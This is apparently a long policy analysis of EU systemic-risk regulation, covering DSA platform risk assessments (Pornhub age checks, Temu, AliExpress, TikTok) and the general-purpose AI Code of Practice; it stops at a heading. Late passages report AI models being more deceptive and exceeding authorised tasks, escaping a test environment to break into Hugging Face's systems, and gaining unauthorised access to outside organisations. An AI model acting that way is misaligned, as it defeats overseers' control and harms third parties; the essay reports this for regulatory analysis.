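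Some outside evidence suggests that the companies' ratings are too favourable. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits. It finds significant gaps between the safeguards the companies describe in Europe and how well those safeguards work according to the documents. Plaintiffs have an interest in highlighting the most damaging documents, but the EU reports contain little data that could rebut them.

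The newest reports still omit important figures. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether this covers all the synthetic content on the platform. Without the total, nobody can calculate what share TikTok missed.

### The Pornhub dispute

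Auditors are supposed to provide an outside check on these assessments. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out most of the early audits. FTI Consulting, a smaller competitor, was more critical in its first audit of X, giving negative opinions even on matters that the Commission was still investigating, including systemic risk. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), this broke with the norm that the three larger firms were trying to establish. X then changed its auditor. Whatever its reasons, this shows that a company can replace an auditor whose judgement it dislikes.

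FTI also audits Pornhub, and has disagreed with it two years in a row. The Commission designated Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos as very large platforms in December 2023, after a campaign by digital rights organisations and other experts (*Very large largely silent*, 2026). In its latest risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. According to Scott and Jahangir, it argued that people would move to less safe alternatives and that adults' privacy would be at risk. FTI rejected these arguments and again rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors.

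Pornhub says it shares the aim of keeping children out, but wants the check to happen on the user's device. In a message to French users, the company argues that repeatedly entering sensitive information exposes people to data breaches, and warns that checks send traffic to thousands of sites that deliberately evade the rules. The message appears in *LOG 135 Document Set* (2025), released by eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator. Pornhub also said its traffic had fallen by 80% when it tried age checks, according to Malwarebytes' *Porn sites probed for allegedly failing to prevent minors from accessing content*. In a statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *EU Accuses World's Biggest Porn Sites of Letting Children Watch Explicit Content*, XVideos argued that checking ages on "four sites out of a million" would not stop minors.

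The Commission opened proceedings against these three sites and a fourth, XNXX, in May 2025 and issued preliminary findings on 26 March 2026. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*, reports two main criticisms. The first is that the companies' assessments gave more importance to commercial concerns, such as reputational damage (Euronews, 2026), than to the risks for minors. This criticism corrects a value judgement that the DSA had already ruled out, because Article 34 requires companies to assess harm to minors and does not mention harm to their own reputation.

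The second criticism is that a child can enter the sites by clicking once to claim to be an adult. The Commission also considers blurred pages and content warnings ineffective. SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* adds that the Commission's guidelines on minors describe age verification as a proportionate and effective measure for adult sites.

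Much of this dispute is factual. Researchers could try to find out how many children the checks keep out, how many of those go to other sites, what they see there, and how often verification services leak data. Pornhub's 80% figure doesn't measure any of these things. Traffic would fall if children stayed away, but also if adults refused to identify themselves or if users hid their location to avoid the check.

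Suppose, as an invented example, that age checks stop 100,000 children from using a pornography site, but 40,000 of them move to other sites where a visit is twice as harmful. Those 40,000 suffer as much harm as 80,000 would have on the original site, so the checks still do as much good as keeping 20,000 children away from pornography altogether. More generally, if a share d of the children move and the other sites are k times as harmful, the checks reduce the total harm to children only if dk is less than 1. Here dk is 0.8. If 60,000 children moved, it would be 1.2 and the checks would do more harm than good. Research can estimate d, but k also depends on a value judgement, such as how bad violent videos are compared with a greater number of ordinary ones.

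Suppose that 5 million adults have to prove their age to achieve this benefit, or 250 adults for each of the 20,000 children. Whether that is worth it depends on how one weighs a child's protection against adults' privacy and convenience. The Commission is developing an app that would let people prove they are old enough without revealing other personal data. If it works, each adult would give up much less privacy.

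XVideos and the Commission also disagree about what a platform is responsible for. XVideos judges a measure by its effect on the internet as a whole, while the Commission holds that each very large platform must comply whatever happens elsewhere. The DSA gives the Commission some support, since Article 34 concerns risks that stem from the provider's own service. But Urfi (2026), in *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat*, a Hungarian report based on the Financial Times, writes that both sides worry that strict conditions on the large sites will push adults and minors to less supervised ones. National regulators are acting against smaller pornography sites in parallel, which should reduce this displacement.

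Urfi also reports that by late November 2026 the four sites had offered coordinated commitments, the Commission had judged them insufficient, and the two sides were negotiating further measures. The companies can expect fines for their past failures regardless of the outcome, so the talks also concern the size of the fines. They have less room to bargain in France, where the law requires pornography sites to check ages. The European courts sided with France on this requirement in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Fin de partie pour Pornhub* (2026).

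The Digital Intimacy Coalition, a network that includes digital rights activists and sex workers, found that the risk assessments by Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos did not fully meet any of its nine criteria. MLex's *Porn platforms' risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026) lists missing methodologies, no treatment of AI-generated content, and too little attention to sexual autonomy and gender-based violence. The coalition chose the criteria, so they reflect its view of which harms matter most.

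### How the Commission steers companies

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the protection of minors recommend, for example, that children's accounts have the highest level of privacy, safety and security by default. The Commission also describes age verification as proportionate for adult sites in general, so it has already weighed the benefit to children against the burden on adults. Because the guidelines are not binding, a company can still argue that another measure protects children equally well, but this has not worked for Pornhub so far.

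The guidelines have also changed what other companies write. Scott and Jahangir found that in 2026, unlike the year before, most of them compared their child protection measures with the guidelines. Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated". Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: access by children under 13 and the recruitment of minors into crime. The Commission's investigation into whether criminals recruit minors on Snapchat gave the company another reason to consider the second risk. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) sees the Commission as increasingly willing to use the guidelines as a practical benchmark in its cases.

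The Commission also influences companies by choosing which risks to ask about. Its formal requests for information oblige companies to explain how they reached their conclusions, and it can use the answers against them, as it did with Temu. Its choices do not always match the companies' priorities. In the discussion that Jahangir published in early 2025, Magdalena Jozwiak of the DSA Observatory said that rabbit holes had featured in at least three of the Commission's enforcement actions, while generative AI, which many platforms stressed in their reports, had hardly featured.

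In other cases the Commission accepts commitments from platforms. TikTok promised to show the full content of advertisements in its public database and to update it more quickly, which addressed all the concerns the Commission had raised, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Meta made commitments about how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Both sets of commitments concern duties that the DSA defines fairly precisely.

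AliExpress's commitments became binding in the same way, with an independent trustee to monitor them. But on the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings on the company's risk assessment and mitigation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. Those findings led to the fine of July 2026. The talks with the pornography sites are therefore an important test, because in a settlement, officials and companies would negotiate between themselves how strictly the sites must check ages.

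The main cases on risk assessment had reached the following stages by early December 2026:

| Service | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Temu | illegal products | fined €200 million in May; action plan due on 28 August |
| AliExpress | illegal products | fined €550 million in July; plans to appeal; action plan due on 20 October |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | access by minors | preliminary findings in March; negotiating commitments |
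| TikTok | addictive design, minors, rabbit holes | preliminary findings in February, July and November |
| Facebook and Instagram | under-13s, addictive design, scam advertisements | preliminary findings, the latest on 3 December |

### Temu and AliExpress

The Commission faulted the method Temu used in its 2024 risk assessment. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists three failures. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often customers come across illegal products. It also did not properly examine whether its recommender system and its promotion by influencers could spread such products further.

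To test Temu's estimate, an independent organisation bought products for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Because the Commission concentrated on selected categories, these purchases cannot show what share of all products on Temu is illegal, but they were enough to show that Temu's estimate was wrong for those categories. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities supported this conclusion.

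Product safety law already sets how dangerous a charger may be, so the Commission did not have to decide that. Its decision to fine Temu did not cover the company's mitigation measures. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026) reports that officials now expect a "state-of-the-art risk assessment" with scientific evidence and effective checks on products and sellers. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* (2026) reports that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said its first assessment no longer reflects its current systems. After receiving the action plan, the Board had one month to give its opinion and the Commission had another month to decide, so a decision was due by about the end of October.

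AliExpress breached the duty to assess risks and the separate duty to mitigate them. Its assessment errors were again mostly factual. The company overestimated how well its system detected illegal products, underestimated its moderators' workload, and did not properly assess how its recommender and advertising systems made the problem worse, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

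The finding on mitigation went further. No marketplace with millions of sellers can keep out every illegal product, so the Commission had to judge how many are too many, and how much effort a company must make to find them, before it could call AliExpress's measures inadequate. On both questions the Commission replaced the company's judgement with its own, though the legislature had already banned the products. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said "Scale is not an excuse" in the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). DW (2026) reports that AliExpress plans to appeal, which could let the courts decide how much freedom companies have in choosing their measures.

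### TikTok's addictive design

No law bans the videos that keep teenagers on TikTok late at night, so the Commission had to rely more on its own judgement. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, argues that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system keep rewarding users with new videos, which feeds the urge to scroll and puts the brain on "autopilot". It cites research that suggests this can lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

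This first part is mainly a criticism of the method. TikTok has data on night-time use, and an assessment of compulsive use that leaves it out is weak by any standard. But two hours on TikTok at night might be a symptom of compulsion or just how a 17-year-old likes to relax, and the Commission has to decide when heavy use becomes a harm. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, says that courts and policymakers are now testing whether "addictive" is the right word.

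On mitigation, the Commission found that users can easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders, and that parental controls demand time and skill from parents. Both findings can be tested. It also concluded that TikTok must change the basic design of its service, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system.

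Justifying these changes requires a value judgement as well as evidence that the existing tools are weak. Some adults enjoy an endless feed and can easily put the phone down, and a redesign would make the app less enjoyable for them in order to protect others. The Commission provisionally judges that the protection justifies this loss. TikTok, which earns money from the time people spend on the app, had weighed these interests differently. The Commission has replaced the company's value judgement with its own, at least until the final decision. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available.

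The Commission's November 2026 findings on rabbit holes follow the same pattern. It again faulted TikTok's assessment, this time for not properly examining how the recommender system can lead users into harmful sequences of videos. It also wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Suppose a user says she does not want to see weight-loss videos but watches each one to the end. A feed based on viewing time will show her more of them. Research can show whether she is happier a month later with that feed or with one based on her stated wishes. But deciding which preference to respect also raises a question about autonomy, and the Commission has sided with the stated preference. TikTok rejects these findings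 too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate".

Parliament and the Council may soon consider part of this question themselves. Isola writes that the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, may require companies to give users effective controls to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Under such a rule, people who like infinite scroll could keep it, whereas the Commission, in its February findings, would have TikTok disable it.

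### The Board's overview and its critics

The DSA also requires the European Board for Digital Services to report each year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The Board and the Commission compiled the first report, published in November 2025, from the companies' risk assessments, audits and transparency data, and from analyses by academics and civil-society organisations.

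*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) summarises the results. Almost all platforms reported risks from illegal content, including child abuse material and terrorist content. Companies and outside groups also feared that recommender systems could promote harmful content to keep people engaged. Online marketplaces reported unapproved medical products. The Board found that AI in content moderation can both create and mitigate risks, and warned that excessive moderation may harm civic discourse and freedom of expression.

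Scott regards the document as inherently political. The US government had been comparing the DSA to censorship, and the Board repeatedly stressed that the law protects free speech. The warning about excessive moderation fits this reading, but the DSA also protects freedom of expression. Regulators disclosed little that the companies had not already reported, and they acknowledged that future editions would need more information from other sources.

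Watolla mainly criticises the Board's method. She compared the overview with the reports that social media companies published in the first two rounds, and found that the Board does not show which sources support which claims. For example, the Board extended the area of civic discourse and elections to cover both the treatment of public figures and false information during crises and disasters. It explained only that several companies and organisations had reported such risks, without naming them. Readers therefore cannot trace who prompted this decision about what a protected interest includes.

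She also objects that the Board listed the risks in the order of Article 34 without assessing which are most prominent or how they differ between services and countries. It also listed mitigation measures without judging whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective, and declined to call them "best or necessarily even good practices". These criticisms are convincing, because the DSA requires the Board to identify prominent risks and best practices and, strictly speaking, it identified neither.

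Watolla also argues, less convincingly, that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised and ignored foreseeable ones. As evidence she quotes the Board's statement that its overview "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". But the Board appears to have meant the opposite, that it was describing risks that might arise without claiming that they had.

The Board published its second report in July 2026. It would find it difficult to produce a real ranking from the companies' own scores. Facebook's "tier 2" and Pinterest's "medium" come from different scales, which reflect different views about whether a harm matters more because it is irreversible or because it affects children. The Board would first have to choose its own weights, which would mean independent national regulators setting priorities for the whole EU.

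## How risks were selected and acceptable levels set for general-purpose AI

The largest platforms had almost no official method to follow when they wrote their first risk assessments, but developers of the most capable AI models received one in advance, in the Code of Practice of July 2025. The experts who drafted the Code chose which systemic risks every signatory must assess, but let each company decide how much of each risk is acceptable.

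### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests, and for gender and geographic diversity. The European Commission reports that over 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society and national governments contributed through more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

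AI developers had more direct access to the drafters than most participants. Like national governments, they had their own workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that use the models, but only as planned for the last round. Developers know which tests they can run, which was a practical reason to consult them closely, but they also had the most to gain from a short list of duties.

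The Code is voluntary, but the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance. The compulsory list of risks therefore strongly influences what developers test for.

### From six compulsory risks to four

In November 2024, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, proposed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic:

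- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- automated AI research, which could speed up AI development unpredictably;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including election interference and loss of trust in the media;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Companies could add other risks, such as mass surveillance or environmental damage, but did not have to. The drafters had not yet decided how to select risks. They asked readers which criteria should determine whether a risk is systemic, and how the list should deal with AI-generated child abuse material.

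The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) objected to covering only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. It feared that "large-scale" would give low priority to discrimination against small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination exists to protect. It also considered "illegal" too narrow, because it is unclear how discrimination law applies to AI models.

The second draft, of December 2024, called the risks outside the compulsory list "additional risks for consideration". The third, of March 2025, called them optional and cut the compulsory list to four risks (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*). Discrimination moved to the optional list, joining privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child abuse material and sexual images made without consent.

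The third draft required companies to define levels of risk, including an unacceptable one, only for the compulsory risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that outside assessors would also examine only the risks a company had selected. Companies were to select an optional risk only if it was "specific to the high impact capabilities" of their models. A developer could decide that discrimination did not meet this condition, and no outside assessor would have to check that decision.

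The drafters' legal reason was that the AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models, but older and weaker models also discriminate and leak personal data. Their practical reason was that many harms to rights depend on how other companies later use a model, which its developer does not control. They thought the AI Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law and the DSA were better suited to these harms.

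Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors suspect another motive. At a workshop for civil society in March 2025, a participant said that the Code had to demand less of AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The authors conclude that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". An anonymous remark is weak evidence for that, and two of the authors were taking part in the drafting. But industry did not get everything it wanted. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, complained that the third draft had kept two of the most problematic categories of risk, to the disadvantage of smaller developers.

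### The negotiators' letter

Later in March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president. Seven had represented Parliament and came from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the talks for the Council. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of the members who had steered the law through Parliament.

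They wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks was "never the intention" of the agreement between Parliament and the Council. They said that using a code of practice to narrow an agreed legal text was "dangerous, undemocratic" and created legal uncertainty. They cited case law under which only the legislature can set the essential rules on a subject, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

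The negotiators' main legal argument was that the drafters had confused two questions. The first is whether a model belongs in the strictest class, and its capabilities matter for that. The second is which risks the provider of such a model must assess, and these are all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators compared this with the DSA, where a platform qualifies through its number of users and must then assess all four groups of risk, whether or not they result from its size.

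They also gave examples of risks that a narrower list might miss. A developer could give its model more extreme political positions, or the model could help a foreign government interfere in an election. Civil-society organisations made a similar appeal in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which focused on fundamental rights and the protection of children.

The letter is good evidence of what these negotiators meant, but it has limited legal weight because eight people cannot speak for Parliament and the Council, and judges interpret the text that the two bodies adopted. It is still politically awkward for unelected drafters to use an interpretation that most of the law's negotiators in Parliament reject.

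### What the definition supports

The drafters have the better argument on the wording of Article 3(65), under which a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators read this condition as a test for models, but Article 51 already contains that test, so on their reading the words would add nothing to the definition. Their comparison with the DSA is also weak, because the DSA lists groups of risk without defining systemic risk.

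Recital 110 supports the negotiators. Its examples of systemic risk include harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy. A recital cannot override an article, but it helps to interpret one, and the legislature is unlikely to have given discrimination as an example if its definition excluded it. CDT adds that, according to the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

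Which risks qualify depends on what "specific to" means. If it means that only the most advanced models create the risk, almost none qualify. Even cyber offence and manipulation would drop off the drafters' list, because people hacked computers and spread propaganda long before such models existed. If it means that advanced capabilities cause the risk or make it substantially worse, both qualify, and so may some kinds of discrimination. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. This research covers only one dialect, so it does not show that bias generally grows with capability, but it is a reason to test before excluding discrimination.

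The second meaning fits the article and the recital better. On that reading, a developer must find out whether its model's capabilities make discrimination worse, and the answer may differ between models. That reading supports neither the third draft's optional list nor the negotiators' view that every harm to rights from such a model is automatically systemic.

The drafters' practical reason has no basis in the definition, which does not exempt risks that other laws cover. Criminal law already forbids hacking and making poison gas, yet both remained on the compulsory list. A developer also controls neither the recruiter who uses its model to sort job applications nor the terrorist who asks it for help. But the recruiter can test and correct its own product, and the law may require it to, while the terrorist will do neither. It is therefore defensible to leave the recruiter to prevent discrimination,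 but only if the other laws actually apply.

CDT found large gaps in the protections that the AI Act and the DSA provide. A product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, in which case there is no duty to assess its effects on rights. Even for high-risk products, only public bodies and some private companies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The business that builds the product usually cannot change the underlying model, and the draft Code gave it little information about how the developer had tested that model for bias. Some developers also do not run a platform large enough to have systemic-risk duties under the DSA.

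Since CDT wrote, ChatGPT has come under the DSA, at least for its search function. But the legislature has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Until then, one of the main laws the drafters relied on will not protect people when an AI system sorts their job applications.

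### The final list

The final text, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, keeps the four compulsory risks and calls them "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
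- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For all other risks, the Code replaces the optional list with a procedure. The company lists the risks its model could create that might be systemic. It must draw on the five interests named in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, economic security and the concentration of power.

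The company then checks each risk against the conditions in that definition, including the disputed one about high-impact capabilities. It also considers six other characteristics, such as whether the harm would be rapid, hard to reverse or caused by only a few people. Finally, it decides which risks are systemic.

The six characteristics fit some harms better than others. An engineered pandemic would be fast and irreversible, and a handful of people could start it. Discrimination in hiring is slow and involves thousands of ordinary decisions. It could still count as systemic because it grows with a model's reach, but it has fewer of the characteristics. Whether speed should make a harm more important is partly a value judgement. Fast harms leave less time to react, but slow ones can go unnoticed for years.

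The position of the main risks changed as follows:

| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Manipulation | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Automated AI research | compulsory | not listed separately | included in loss of control |
| Discrimination | compulsory if large-scale and illegal | optional | company must consider it |
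| Other fundamental rights, such as privacy | optional | optional | company must consider them |
| Harm to democracy other than by manipulation | optional | optional | company must consider it |

The definition of manipulation also narrowed. The first draft included large-scale misinformation and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which a chatbot might cause without anyone intending it. The final text requires strategic distortion. If a model often gives voters the wrong polling date by mistake, its developer must consider this as a possible risk to democratic processes, but probably not as manipulation.

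The final Code "tries to split the difference", as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes. It includes the duty to consider risks to rights and democracy that the negotiators wanted, but keeps the drafters' condition about high-impact capabilities. A developer must now describe to the AI Office how it looked for these risks, which was easier to avoid under the third draft's wording. It can still conclude that none of them is systemic, in which case it does not have to set acceptable levels for them.

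### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Each signatory first writes a safety and security framework containing its acceptance criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

For each of the four specified risks, the company has to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It also describes which safeguards it would need at each tier.

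The company then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm, either as a number or with a word such as "moderate". Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already judged safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards.

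If the provider finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment. These rules apply to developing and using a model as well as to selling it.

Companies with the same test result can reach different decisions if they define their risk tiers differently. In an invented example, two companies test whether their models help beginners with a dangerous laboratory task. In both tests, 10% of beginners succeed without the model and 18% with it, so the model multiplies the success rate by 1.8. Company A considers extra safeguards necessary if a model doubles the success rate, and company B if it triples it. Each reduces its limit by a quarter as a safety margin, to 1.5 for A and 2.25 for B. Company A must therefore add safeguards, while company B can release its model without them.

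The companies agree on the facts and both followed the procedure. The Code requires each to justify its criteria and explain how they keep the risk acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that providers determine this level themselves. It considers the order of the steps the main protection, because a company that has fixed its criteria in advance cannot quietly relax them when a profitable model fails a test.

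That protection is useful but incomplete, because a company can revise its framework as long as it records what it changed and why, and gives the new version to the AI Office. The Office would have to distinguish an honest revision after new research from a convenient one before a product launch, since both would leave such a record.

The drafters also dropped a requirement to define an unacceptable level of risk. The first draft required companies to define a tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and the third required an unacceptable tier for each compulsory risk. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not yet reached. A company can meet that requirement by listing stronger safeguards for each higher tier, without naming a capability so dangerous that it would not build the model.

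Before releasing the model, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The company must also say whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision. The Code mentions surveys and community consultations as possible sources of information about a risk, but does not require the company to ask members of the public how much risk they would accept. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "as necessary", so the public may not see the full criteria (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an online edition by one of the drafters).

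### Where developers draw the line

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for such a framework, with example wording and placeholders for companies to fill in. Three large developers had already published their own safety policies, and the 2025 versions show how differently companies fill in such details.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Under that definition, a model that treated millions of people unfairly would matter only if the economic damage were enormous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also concentrate on catastrophic harm, but the three companies did not set formal capability thresholds for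 the same risks:

| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | threshold | threshold | threshold |
| Cyberattacks | threshold | no threshold, under observation | threshold |
| Automated AI research | threshold | threshold | threshold |
| Manipulation | no threshold, covered by other policies | no threshold | threshold |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own five months later. Both companies knew the same research, so they probably disagreed about which harms belong in a framework for catastrophes. The Code requires each signatory to define measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, even if its own policy has none.

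Even where all three have a threshold, its wording leaves room for judgement. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is whether a model gives beginners "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is whether a model can "significantly" help people with a basic technical education. Neither policy defines these words numerically. OpenAI's fixed baseline is stricter than a comparison with the latest rival models, which would make a new model look harmless as long as the others were equally dangerous.

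OpenAI showed that a company can take its own standards seriously when, in September 2026, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, it did so because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relays that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The Code lists both behaviours as possible causes of loss of control.

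OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the decision, so its standards are more than a formality. But OpenAI wrote those standards, tested the model against them and decided how to respond to the result. If it had tolerated slightly more deception, the same test results might have allowed a release. A competitor with a looser standard could release a model that behaves just as badly, and would not have to answer for it until the Commission objected.

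### What the Commission can do if it disagrees

Following the Code does not prove that a company complies with the law, so the Commission can reject a signatory's judgement. Its powers increase in steps. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require the company to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the company under Article 101.

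The Commission receives the company's report before the release, but the company does not need its approval to release the model. To stop company B in the invented example, officials would have to argue that a model that multiplies beginners' success by 1.8 is too dangerous without safeguards. They would be making the same kind of value judgement as the company, and the legislature has given them no figure to rely on.

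Regulators would find it easier to show that a company had skipped a test or ignored its own framework. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. That makes enforcement more predictable, but a company that carefully follows lenient criteria has less to fear from it than one that sometimes breaks strict ones.

### Who signed, and enforcement since August 2026

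The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has the same legal duties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

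More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two strands, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the Office or had not published the required summaries of their training data.

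The safety questions were urgent because in July OpenAI's models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, as 高 reports, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

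In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient.

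Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, partly because a model can do damage during testing, before its developer has put it on the market. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, which supports the Commission's authority over such cases. But the duty falls on providers of models in the strictest class, and it is less clear when an unreleased model enters that class. If the Act did not cover models until their release, the Commission would have little power over the period in which developers first discover what their most capable models can do.

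Virkkunen said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These topics mostly concern method, as did the Commission's early criticisms of platforms under the DSA. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet told any developer that its acceptance criteria allow too much risk.

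## Which choices EU law reserves to the legislature

EU law requires Parliament and the Council to make political choices themselves, meaning choices that weigh conflicting interests. They may delegate only the work of carrying those choices out. The rule began with a dispute over scrap metal in the 1950s, and the courts have since applied it in cases about border guards, vacuum cleaners and financial regulators. Andrea Palumbo, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argues that the systemic-risk duties in the DSA and the AI Act break this rule because they leave political choices to companies and the Commission, but no court has ruled on his argument yet.

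### Meroni and the scrap levy

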